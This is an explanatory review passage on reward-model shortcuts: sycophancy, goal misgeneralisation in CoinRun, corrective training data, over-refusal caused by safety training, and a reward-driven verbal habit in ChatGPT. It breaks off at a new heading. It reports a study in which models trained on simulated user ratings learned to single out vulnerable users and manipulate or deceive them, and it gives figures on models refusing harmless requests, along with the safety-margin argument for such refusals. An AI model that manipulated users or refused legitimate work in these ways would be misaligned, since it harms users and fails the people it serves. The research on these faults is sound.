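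A developer who considers lists a shortcut disagrees with the raters, who prefer them, so collecting more labels from the same people won't correct the reward model. Formatting also covers several features that need separate checks. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks separately.

#### Agreement with the user

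In the controlled pairs, the sycophantic version praised the user and agreed with the opinion in the question, for example that modern art is lazy. People preferred the sycophantic version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, so by the overall rate the reward models added no sycophancy.

Yet the reward models chose differently from the majority on 40.6% of these pairs. If both had picked the sycophantic version at random half the time, they would have differed on 50%. The reward models therefore predicted when people welcome agreement only slightly better than chance. This matters because agreeing with a user isn't a fault when the user is right.

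Language models acting as judges did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version in about 75–85% of pairs. These models are now old, but developers do use language models in place of human raters, and a similar problem appears in later work. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences from Gemma, an open Google model, which was following a written constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The study measured the consequences by comparing ratings of identical content when the user had expressed approval or disapproval of it. Penalising sycophancy in the reward narrowed the gap between these ratings.

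This evidence doesn't rule out that human raters reward agreement, because people who vote on somebody else's conversation have no stake in the opinions expressed in it. *Reward Bias Substitution* summarises earlier work which found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference. Open flattery and quiet agreement are different features, and raters may recognise the first but still reward the second.

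### When users' ratings become the reward

Users who rate answers to their own questions have a stake in those answers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers, and that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

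OpenAI's usual tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. OpenAI relied on these results and released the model, although some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's account is plausible and unusually frank, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and published no comparison with and without the ratings.

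Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated user ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking assistance. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users when that earned better ratings. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

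The feature these models acted on was whether the conversation showed signs that the user would reward manipulation, so a check on randomly chosen users would mostly find good behaviour. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out bad answers. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, making the manipulation subtler. Because the researchers built the vulnerable users into the simulation, the experiment shows that a model can learn to identify such users through training, but not how common they are among real users.

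### Raters who want different things

Raters differ, so there may be no single feature they all care about for a reward model to learn. Suppose two answers are equally helpful and only one uses a list. Half of the raters choose the list 73% of the time, and the other half choose it 27% of the time. A single reward model fitted to all their labels predicts that each answer will be chosen 50% of the time, which is wrong for every rater.

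Raters disagree about whether responses should use lists. Movva and colleagues gave each Community Alignment rater a separate coefficient for every feature and estimated how much the coefficients varied between raters. The coefficient for using prose instead of lists averaged −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42, nearly twice that of any other feature. They estimate that 18% of raters prefer prose, although it is the least popular feature overall.

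One reply is to share the features and fit the weights to each person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) developed this into a full reward model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, a NeurIPS paper. The score of an answer for person h is

score = w_h1 × feature 1 + w_h2 × feature 2 + …

The model learns the features from everybody's labels. For a new person, it keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which takes far fewer labels than training a new reward model.

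The measured benefit of personal weights can be modest. When Movva and colleagues fitted each person's weight for the list feature alone, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, predictions on the person's other conversations improved by up to 1.1%. They chose that feature because little can go wrong if a model learns that somebody likes paragraphs. Fitting personal weights for political features could give people only answers they already agree with, and a personal weight on flattery would give the most flattery to those who reward it.

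Individual weights also can't fix a bad feature. If the shared features mix helpfulness with length, changing the weights can't separate them for any rater. The Community Alignment raters who rejected the advice about second-hand outfits would each get a negative weight on sustainability, though most of them probably disliked being given an answer to a question nobody had asked.

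## When does a correction change the feature a model uses?

A reward model that confuses helpfulness with length needs training pairs in which the more helpful answer isn't also the longer one. In the two-feature case, the better answer was always 1 unit more helpful and 4 units longer, so people's choices determined only the sum w1 + 4·w2, which was 1.386. Suppose the developers add pairs in which the better answer is 1 unit more helpful but 4 units shorter. Its score minus the other answer's is w1 − 4·w2, so the labels on these pairs give a second equation for w1 and w2.

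If people still choose the more helpful answer 80% of the time, the equations are

w1 + 4·w2 = 1.386

w1 − 4·w2 = 1.386

The only solution is w = (1.386, 0), which gives length no weight. If people choose the more helpful answer only 60% of the time, the right-hand side of the second equation becomes ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405, and the solution is w = (0.896, 0.123). Length keeps a positive weight because people do favour it. Given two equally helpful answers, this model predicts that people will pick the one that is 4 units longer 62% of the time. A developer who thinks length shouldn't count at all would need different labels, since more labels of the same kind would only confirm the weight of 0.123.

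The share of new pairs doesn't appear in the solution, so with unlimited labels and training, 1% new pairs would give the same weights as 50%. But with only 10 new pairs among 1,000, chance has a large effect. Even if people prefer the more helpful answer 80% of the time, they will choose it six times or fewer in about one in eight such batches, and the model will then keep some weight on length. The new pairs also have little effect on the loss. Moving from the old weights (0.082, 0.326) to the correct ones lowers the average loss only from 0.508 to 0.500, and near the solution, gradient descent converges about 27 times more slowly than it would with equal numbers of both kinds of pair.

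All of this holds exactly for the linear model but not for deep networks in general, because they can satisfy both equations in other ways. For example, if every new pair is about cooking, a deep network can score cooking answers on helpfulness and all other answers on length, and still fit every label.

### Moving the coin

The best-known test of such a correction uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level, dodges enemies and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. The agent received 10 points only for collecting the coin, so its reward was correct, unlike the feeding robot's. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently.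 They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it often, so the raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

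Langosco and colleagues then trained further agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels made the agents go for the coin much more often, and doing it in more levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a different correction, spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level. The agent then collected coins placed anywhere, not only near the end.

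The correction had to be much larger in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to run to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, which they gradually enlarged. The mouse improved, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This may be partly because running towards the corner still brought the mouse close to the cheese. But that can't be the only reason, because coins in the last 20% of a CoinRun level were also close to the end, and a smaller correction was enough there.

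These experiments are several years old and used small networks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a small share of corrective levels may not be enough. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each maze, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. The average return of an agent that always runs to the corner is then at most 0.01 below the best possible. Real training stops near the best possible average, and if it stops within 0.01 of it, it can end with this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this in general, but the theorem shows only that the bad outcome is possible. Which policy the network learns depends on its biases, and in CoinRun a 2% share of corrective levels made a large difference.

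Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent on the levels where its regret is highest, instead of on a fixed mix. An agent's *regret* in a level is the best possible return minus the return it gets. The corner-running mouse has a regret of 0 in ordinary mazes and up to 1 in the rare ones. If an adversary keeps choosing the levels with the highest regret, the mouse will see mostly those rare mazes until it learns to go to the cheese. The researchers prove that an agent that nearly minimises its highest regret across levels also does nearly as well as possible on any mix of them. In their gridworld experiments, existing regret-based methods still sometimes produced agents that pursued the wrong goal, but less often than training on a fixed mix did.

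The method doesn't require anyone to know what the shortcut is, but it needs a way to generate the rare levels and a reward that is correct in them. A game provides both. With human feedback, someone has to write the unusual answers and someone else has to judge them well.

### Feedback that names the feature

A preference label carries at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a person also says which of eight features decided the choice, that adds at most three more bits, since three yes-or-no questions can pick one item out of eight. The extra bits are useful because they identify the deciding feature, which the label leaves open.

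*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to construct the missing pairs. A person makes a choice and describes the features that mattered. The method assumes that the features they left out didn't matter, swaps those features' values between the two options, and keeps the label. Suppose somebody chooses the longer, more helpful answer and mentions only helpfulness. Swapping the lengths gives a pair in which the more helpful answer is 4 units shorter but still wins. If everybody answers this way, the 80% carries over to the new pairs, and length no longer predicts the winner across the combined data. This requires no further questions.

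Peng and colleagues also ask about features one at a time, for example which of two mushrooms has the better colour. The training loss combines both kinds of answer:

loss = (1 − β) × loss on whole-option choices + β × loss on feature choices

A β of 0.5 worked best. The formula assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of separate feature scores, an assumption that suits mushrooms better than essays.

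In one experiment, 36 people played mushroom foragers. Each mushroom had six features, such as colour, smell and weight, and each feature had three possible values. The researchers taught participants to calculate a mushroom's tastiness using a scoring rule that counted one, three or all six features. Twelve people only compared mushrooms, twelve also compared each feature, and twelve did both and described the features that mattered. Everyone answered 30 questions. Reward models trained on the third group's answers were the most accurate for a given number of comparisons, especially when few features counted.

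People who gave descriptions did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration than those who only compared mushrooms, and they took no longer. With twelve people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. A more important limit is that the experiment shows only that people can report which features matter in a rule they have just learned. They may be much worse at reporting why they prefer one chatbot answer to another.

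Swapping features is also hard in text, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. For example, there is no simple way to exchange the toxicity of two answers. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for new pairs by putting the reason for a preference into the loss.

1. A trainable network turns each recorded attempt at a task into a vector. A fixed language model turns the stated reason, such as "because the cube is larger", into another vector.
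2. The method splits the attempt's vector into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it. The reward is a dot product with a vector for the task, so it splits into two parts as well.
3. The usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to the reason part alone, which therefore has to account for the person's choice.
4. Another loss penalises the squared difference between the two attempts' remaining rewards. This stops everything other than the reason from accounting for the choice.
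5. A final term limits how much of the total reward the reason part can make up.

The same idea determines the weights in the two-feature case with the original pairs. If the reason is always helpfulness, the penalty applies to (4·w2)² and pushes w2 to zero. w1 alone then has to produce the 80%, so it becomes 1.386.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms that had to move the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing and pushing tasks. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still scored the right attempt higher. The table shows results for models trained on two tasks at once.

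| Input and task | Labels only | Reason as an extra objective | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical state, picking | 60.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Numerical state, placing | 82.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| Images, picking | 16.7% | 29.0% | 70.7% |
| Images, pushing | 67.3% | 81.3% | 98.7% |

Before the swap, every model in the table scored at least 84%. An accuracy of 16.7% is far below chance, so that reward model was mostly relying on colour. Adding only the training to recognise the reason helped much less than the full method. Most of the benefit came from the loss term that stops other features from explaining the choice. Without it, average accuracy on the numerical tasks after the swap fell from 87.2% to 72.6%.

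Not every label needs a reason. Accuracy on the numerical picking task was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. But adding reasons can also lower accuracy. When the researchers trained on four tasks at once, accuracy on pulling a cube fell from 90.7% with labels only to 86.0% with reasons. The results are averages over only three runs, and the researchers generated all the labels and reasons automatically, so the experiments show what reliable reasons can do in simulation.

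### Choosing which question to ask

Developers can also get more from ordinary preference labels by choosing the pairs carefully, an approach called *active learning*. In a linear reward model, the information that one label gives about a particular change in the weights is

p × (1 − p) × (how much that change would alter the pair's score difference)²

where p is the probability that a person picks the first answer. Take a change that adds 4 to w1 and subtracts 1 from w2. It leaves w1 + 4·w2 the same, so it doesn't alter the score difference in any of the original pairs, and their labels give no information about it. In a pair where the more helpful answer is 4 units shorter, the same change alters the difference by 8.

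The factor p × (1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when people are evenly split, and falls to about 0.05 when they agree 95% of the time. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds on this by choosing near-ties, the most ambiguous pairs. This works well in the two-feature case. Under the weights (0.082, 0.326), if two answers are equally long and one is 1 unit more helpful, the model gives the more helpful one only a 52% chance of being chosen, so the pair is nearly tied. If people choose that answer 80% of the time, the helpfulness weight w1 becomes 1.386, and the original equation gives a length weight w2 of zero.

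Two answers that match in both length and helpfulness are also tied, but comparing them teaches the model nothing. A selection rule therefore also has to favour variety. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) combines these aims for language reward models by choosing pairs that cover the model's representations widely and have moderate differences in reward. It applies the information formula to the network's linear last layer. It reports better performance than other selection methods on several open language models and datasets, and a further gain in labelling efficiency from comparing answers to different prompts.

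A method can get more accuracy out of each label without removing a shortcut. Chen and colleagues tested for shortcut removal in gridworlds where a model could treat calm water as a sign of success. In the empty room, standard preference learning had an average return of 12.90, while one active method reached 14.66 and another only 7.33. Across the six tasks, these two methods were often statistically indistinguishable from learning without choosing the questions.

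Chen and colleagues' own method did better, with an average return of 18.13 in the empty room. It picks the recorded attempt whose rank would be most informative, then asks people to compare that attempt with others until it has a place in a full ranking. Placing it produces labels comparing it with every attempt already ranked. The method had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but with five runs per task the statistical support is weak. They also used fairly clean labels and warn that noise could be a problem, presumably because one wrong answer can misplace an attempt and create many wrong labels.

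The most obvious active method is to show labellers what the policy has learned to do. Tien and colleagues tried this with simulated labels. In each round, they took 10 attempts from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with earlier attempts, added the results to the training data, and updated the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model predicted held-out preferences very well, but the policy still performed poorly. They describe this as a preliminary exploration and don't establish why it failed, but it suggests that labelling a reward model's failures may not be enough to fix it.

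### Changing one feature at a time

Developers can also write informative pairs instead of searching for them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that does this for language reward models. A language model lists the qualities that should matter in an answer to a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, while changing as little else as possible. The version that is better on that quality is labelled as preferred.

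Such edits rarely change only one feature. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and training on the pair would then reward length again. Crome therefore adds pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question. Two answers about exercise are equally useless to someone who asked about tyre pressure, whatever their length, so the method labels them a tie. In the two-feature case, a tie between answers that differ only in length gives 4·w2 = 0, so the weight on length must be zero. Crome doesn't need a list of shortcuts to do this, because the two answers can differ in tone, formatting or anything else that has no bearing on the new question.

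Srivastava and colleagues trained a reward model on the original data, then kept the edited pairs on which it was unsure or wrong. Their method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It also helped reward models pick the best of many answers, and the benefit persisted as the number of answers grew. Larger sets are a harder test because they are more likely to contain an answer with some rare feature that the reward model overrates.

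These are good results, but they don't show which shortcuts the reward models stopped using. The method also relies on a language model's judgement of quality. If that model counts thoroughness as a quality and pads answers to make them more thorough, the edited pairs will teach the reward model to favour padding, and the tied pairs will have to undo this.

### Why corrections fail

Developers often don't know which feature they need to correct. Even in CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues controlled every level, the agent might have learned to move right or to move towards the wall at the end. To find out, they made the wall passable. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 trials in which it got there, so it had learned to move right. But its *critic*, the part that predicts future reward and guides the agent's training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. The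 agent had therefore learned two different shortcuts, and watching it play ordinary levels would not have revealed either of them.

A network may also learn the correction as an exception, and the coloured cubes provide some evidence of this. Training on picking and pushing together should have discouraged the use of colour, since the larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other. Yet with images and labels only, accuracy on picking after the colour swap was 16.7%, the same as when the model was trained on picking alone. The model could fit both tasks by favouring red when picking and blue when pushing, and it seems to have done so for picking. Training on four tasks raised accuracy to 53.3%, so more varied corrections helped. The CoinRun agent learned from coins near the end and then collected them everywhere, so networks don't always learn corrections as exceptions.

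Nobody in these experiments deliberately gave a model false reasons, so there is no direct evidence of how much harm that does. Hwang and colleagues assume that reasons are reliable and list this as a limitation. In one set of tasks they drew each reason at random, favouring features that contributed more to the reward, so some reasons named a minor factor. They did not vary how often this happened. In the two-feature case, if people choose the better answer because it is more helpful but say they liked its length, the loss pushes the weights to (0, 0.347), which gives helpfulness no weight.

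Finally, another shortcut may take over once a correction has removed the first. The itch-scratching reward that Tien and colleagues studied put extra weight on two joints, but it also used a signed distance, as the feeding reward did. Removing irrelevant inputs could at most fix the fault with the joints, because distance is relevant to the task. A test set containing only pairs that separate the joint movements from success would show that this correction had worked, even if the robot still missed the itch.

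## Why does training to refuse harmful requests make models refuse harmless ones?

Refusal training often generalises too far. Developers fine-tune a language model on harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. The core feature is harmful intent, but harmful requests also have harmless parts, and in the training data a refusal follows those too. A model that generalises along those parts will refuse requests that nobody meant it to refuse. This overgeneralisation is called *over-refusal*.

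*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as genuine customers. The deceit makes the request harmful, but the request also contains "can you help me" and "create a video", and in this example both phrases are paired with refusal exactly as often as the deceit is. The paper calls such harmless cues *refusal triggers*.

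Developers usually add harmless requests with helpful answers, which should teach the model that "can you help me" is innocent. This may not work, as an invented example shows. Suppose the phrase occurs in 75 of 250 harmful requests but in only 10 of 22,000 general ones, because most of those are terse commands. Then 75 of the 85 requests with the phrase, or 88%, end in refusal. Doubling the general data lowers this only to 79%. If the developers instead use 250 harmless requests that keep the innocent wording of the harmful ones, the phrase occurs 75 times in each group. It then no longer predicts refusal, while the deceit in the harmful requests still does so every time.

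### Refusing what is left of a harmful request

To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request, changing only what was needed to remove the harm. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of the cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o then wrote three versions of each harmless rewrite, progressively further from it. Level 1 is a paraphrase, level 2 may drop one detail, and level 3 may drop any number of details.

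They fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, which rarely refused anything beforehand, to minimise

loss = α × loss on refusals of harmful requests + (1 − α) × loss on answers to harmless requests

The model learns from refusals alone when α = 1, and also from general harmless requests when α = 0.2. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless rewrites.

| Test requests | Before training | Refusals alone | With general harmless data |
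|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewrite | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Level 1 | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| Level 2 | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Level 3 | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The third column is weak evidence for triggers, because that model was trained only on refusals and could fit its training data by refusing everything. The last column is stronger evidence. That model was also trained on answered requests, yet it refused seven in ten of the rewrites, and it refused fewer as the wording moved away from the training request. Some of that decline may be because the level 3 requests are also vaguer.

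### Why 248 examples did more than 22,000

To reduce these refusals, Xue and colleagues used the harmless rewrites as the harmless examples in the training data. They compared 248 of these matched requests with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions.

| Llama 3 model's response | Before training | 22,000 general requests | 248 matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses school mathematics | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
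| Refuses database coding | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refuses ordinary user questions | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Refuses harmless requests that look harmful | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Complies with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

The mathematics result is odd because a sum about apples shares almost no wording with a fake testimonial. Alpaca instructions may have a distinctive style, in which case a model could fit the mixed training data perfectly by refusing anything not written in that style. It would then refuse mathematics problems too, though the paper doesn't test this explanation. The same rule wouldn't fit training data that included matched harmless requests, because they read like the harmful ones.

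The paper's text claims that matched data bring refusals below their level before safety training, but its tables mostly show otherwise. They cover five sets of harmless test requests for each of four combinations of model and training method. Refusals were more frequent after safety training than before it in 16 of the 20 comparisons, equally frequent in two and less frequent in two.

The matched data also made the model somewhat less safe. Compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.36% to 7.95%, and from 8.22% to 25.33% when the researchers trained the same model with reinforcement learning. Both higher rates are still far below the 85.71% before training, but 25.33% is high.

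The match also has to be close. When the researchers trained on the level 2 rewrites, which may be missing only one detail, the model refused 54.56% of ordinary user questions, almost as many as with general data. All these figures come from counting stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a reply that dodges the request without using one of those phrases counts as compliance.

### Refusal spreads between similar requests

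Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain over-refusal without singling out particular words. When a model learns to refuse one request, its probability of refusing another changes roughly in proportion to how similar the two are to the model:

change in P(refusal of new request) ∝ K(new request, training request)

The researchers estimated the neural tangent kernel for the first token of the answer, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that look harmful, and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between the first two groups stayed high throughout training. A step that teaches the model to refuse a question about "terminating" people one dislikes therefore also pushes it towards refusing a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

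Refusals of harmful and harmless-looking prompts rose together during training. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probability of refusal temporarily reached about 10% even on ordinary prompts, such as a question about how hurricanes form.

This is compatible with the trigger account, since shared wording is one reason a model may treat two requests alike. On this account, though, part of the cause predates safety training, because pretraining has already led the model to represent harmful and harmless requests similarly. Lu and colleagues therefore add a stage before safety training that pushes apart the model's internal representations of 250 harmless-looking and 500 harmful prompts. They then run the usual training on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with safe responses.

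With this extra stage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the harmless-looking prompts in a test called OR-Bench, up from 34%. Its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts barely changed, from 95% to 94%. Adding harmless-looking prompts with answers to the training data instead raised the share answered to only 53%, and didn't improve the other two models' results on this test. Those prompts weren't written to match the harmful ones in training, so the poor result is consistent with the finding that loosely matched prompts help little.

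The extra stage lowered Llama 3's accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points on each of five multiple-choice tests of general ability, though Qwen2.5-7B improved on two of them.

### How much can one word matter?

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of single words in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They made two versions of each prompt, one with an alarming word such as "bomb" and one with a neutral word of the same length such as "garden", and compared the model's internal states just before it began to answer. Across 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, much of the difference lay in one shared direction. Shifting Qwen3.5-4B's state along that direction on 256 harmless prompts raised refusal by 5.8 points, so the direction itself affects refusal.

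The researchers then measured how far each of 71,583 words moved the model along this direction. Slurs, sexual terms and words for violent crimes moved it furthest towards refusal, but a word's effect depended on the prompt. "Bomb" ranked at the 97th percentile when added to harmless prompts that the model already tended to refuse, and only at the 70th when added to ordinary prompts that it almost always answered.

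In harmless prompts that the models refused, replacing one influential word with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word with little influence changed it by at most 2 points. The synonyms didn't always preserve the meaning. Two other language models, used as judges, accepted only 61% and 79% of the edited prompts as the same request. The edits that both accepted probably give a fairer estimate of the effect of wording alone, and they lowered the refusal rate by 2 to 16 points.

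A model's reaction to a word can also involve the word's meaning. When Zhang and colleagues added ten of the most alarming words to ordinary prompts, refusal rose by 37 points compared with adding neutral words, and in nearly all the refusals the models treated the added word as part of the request. The study didn't compare models before and after safety training, so it doesn't show that the training created this sensitivity.

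### How often do leading models refuse harmless requests?

How often models in 2026 refuse harmless requests depends heavily on what people ask. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six commercial models prompts from ten public tests and found that they now refuse few of the harmless prompts in the classic over-refusal tests. The first such test, XSTest, dates from 2023 and contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording. Developers have had years to prepare for it, so the good results may reflect familiarity with the tests more than how models handle harmless requests in general.

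Models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them across nine languages and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Some models refuse specialised tasks far more often. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 returned blocks on nearly all rare-disease diagnosis questions, while Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which asks models to simulate environments in text, Opus 5 refused 63.97% of items and Fable 5 refused 80.21%.

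Many of these refusals come from a separate *classifier*, a model that screens requests or answers and can block them. Jordan counted these blocks separately from the models' own refusals, because nothing a user says in the conversation can change them. A classifier can learn shortcuts too, but the fine-tuning experiments on small models don't show which ones these classifiers use. Further training of the chat model can't remove the classifier's blocks either.

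### Telling caution from a reaction to wording

Developers can reply that some of these refusals are deliberate. According to *GlobeBench*, Anthropic says that its classifiers include a safety margin and can therefore block benign work such as general IT administration. This argument is strong when answering a harmful request does much more harm than refusing a harmless one. If it does 1,000 times as much, refusing is better whenever the chance that a request is harmful exceeds 1 in 1,001. A developer who accepts that ratio should tolerate hundreds of needless refusals for every harmful request stopped.

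But caution should follow risk. A test can hold the task fixed and vary only the risk, which is what Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, did with 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in a set pose the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and one from a tightly controlled germ or toxin. The measure is

Youden's J = refusal rate at the highest risk − refusal rate at the lowest risk

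A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. The results below, from May 2026, include blocks by the providers' filters. The last column covers 15 separate requests that openly seek harm.

| Model | Refuses lowest risk | Refuses highest risk | J | Refuses openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
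| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |

Opus 4.7 refused harmless requests more than twice as often as Opus 4.6. A safety margin is a poor justification for this increase, because Opus 4.6 already refused every request in the highest-risk tier. GPT-5.5 refused requests in the middle tier slightly less often (51.9%) than harmless ones, which is hard to explain as caution about the protein.

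However, a low J isn't always a fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the high-risk requests but refused nearly all the openly harmful ones. It may refuse based on intent, since even the high-risk requests in the main test have a legitimate research purpose.

A high J doesn't prove good judgement either. Changing the protein also changes its name, so a system that reacts to words such as "toxin" could score well. Ruling this out requires the opposite kind of disambiguating example, in which the wording changes but the risk stays the same.

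*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) includes an accidental example of over-refusal. It tested models on choices between a sure option and a gamble. On one harmless task, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. The refusals came from a filter without an explanation, so their cause is unknown. But the order of the options doesn't change how harmful the request is, so a safety margin can't justify both rates.

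## Does a behaviour rewarded in one context stay there?

Refusal training can make a model refuse requests quite unlike the ones it was trained on. A behaviour can also spread from one context to another, such as to a new conversation topic or a different *system prompt*, the text a developer places before the user's first message. Developers often train a behaviour under a single system prompt and expect it to appear only with that prompt. But if every training example has the same prompt, the data are underspecified, because they fit "do this when the prompt is present" and "always do this" equally well.

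### The goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training of one optional personality.

Creature metaphors became even more common with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a nerdy, playful and wise mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of the word as the average response without that personality.

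OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. Playfulness was presumably the core feature, and creature words were a shortcut.

This explains the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt, where the reward did not apply. Mentions can grow at a similar rate in both settings and still be far more common under the prompt. Suppose they rose from 2% to 10% of Nerdy responses and from 0.02% to 0.1% of the rest. Both rates would have grown fivefold, and the Nerdy rate would still be 100 times the other. Someone who looked only at the change in percentage points would wrongly conclude that the habit had stayed where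 it was rewarded.

Reused outputs probably spread the habit further. Developers often save answers that a model produces during reinforcement learning and later use them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward favours playful answers and some of those mention goblins, the saved examples mention goblins too. A model that imitates them produces more goblins, which can end up in the next set of examples. The model then no longer has to generalise from the Nerdy prompt to other prompts, because the fine-tuning data teach the habit directly. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

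OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant"; The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces it. Such an instruction suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the weights.

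OpenAI doesn't describe the Nerdy reward as direct human ratings, so the case shows how a reward can spread a behaviour, but not that human preferences started it. The account is also OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't check the audit. OpenAI published no comparison between a model trained with the Nerdy reward and an otherwise identical one trained without it. The similar rise with and without the prompt is good evidence that the behaviour spread, but it doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused outputs.

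### Distance from the default persona

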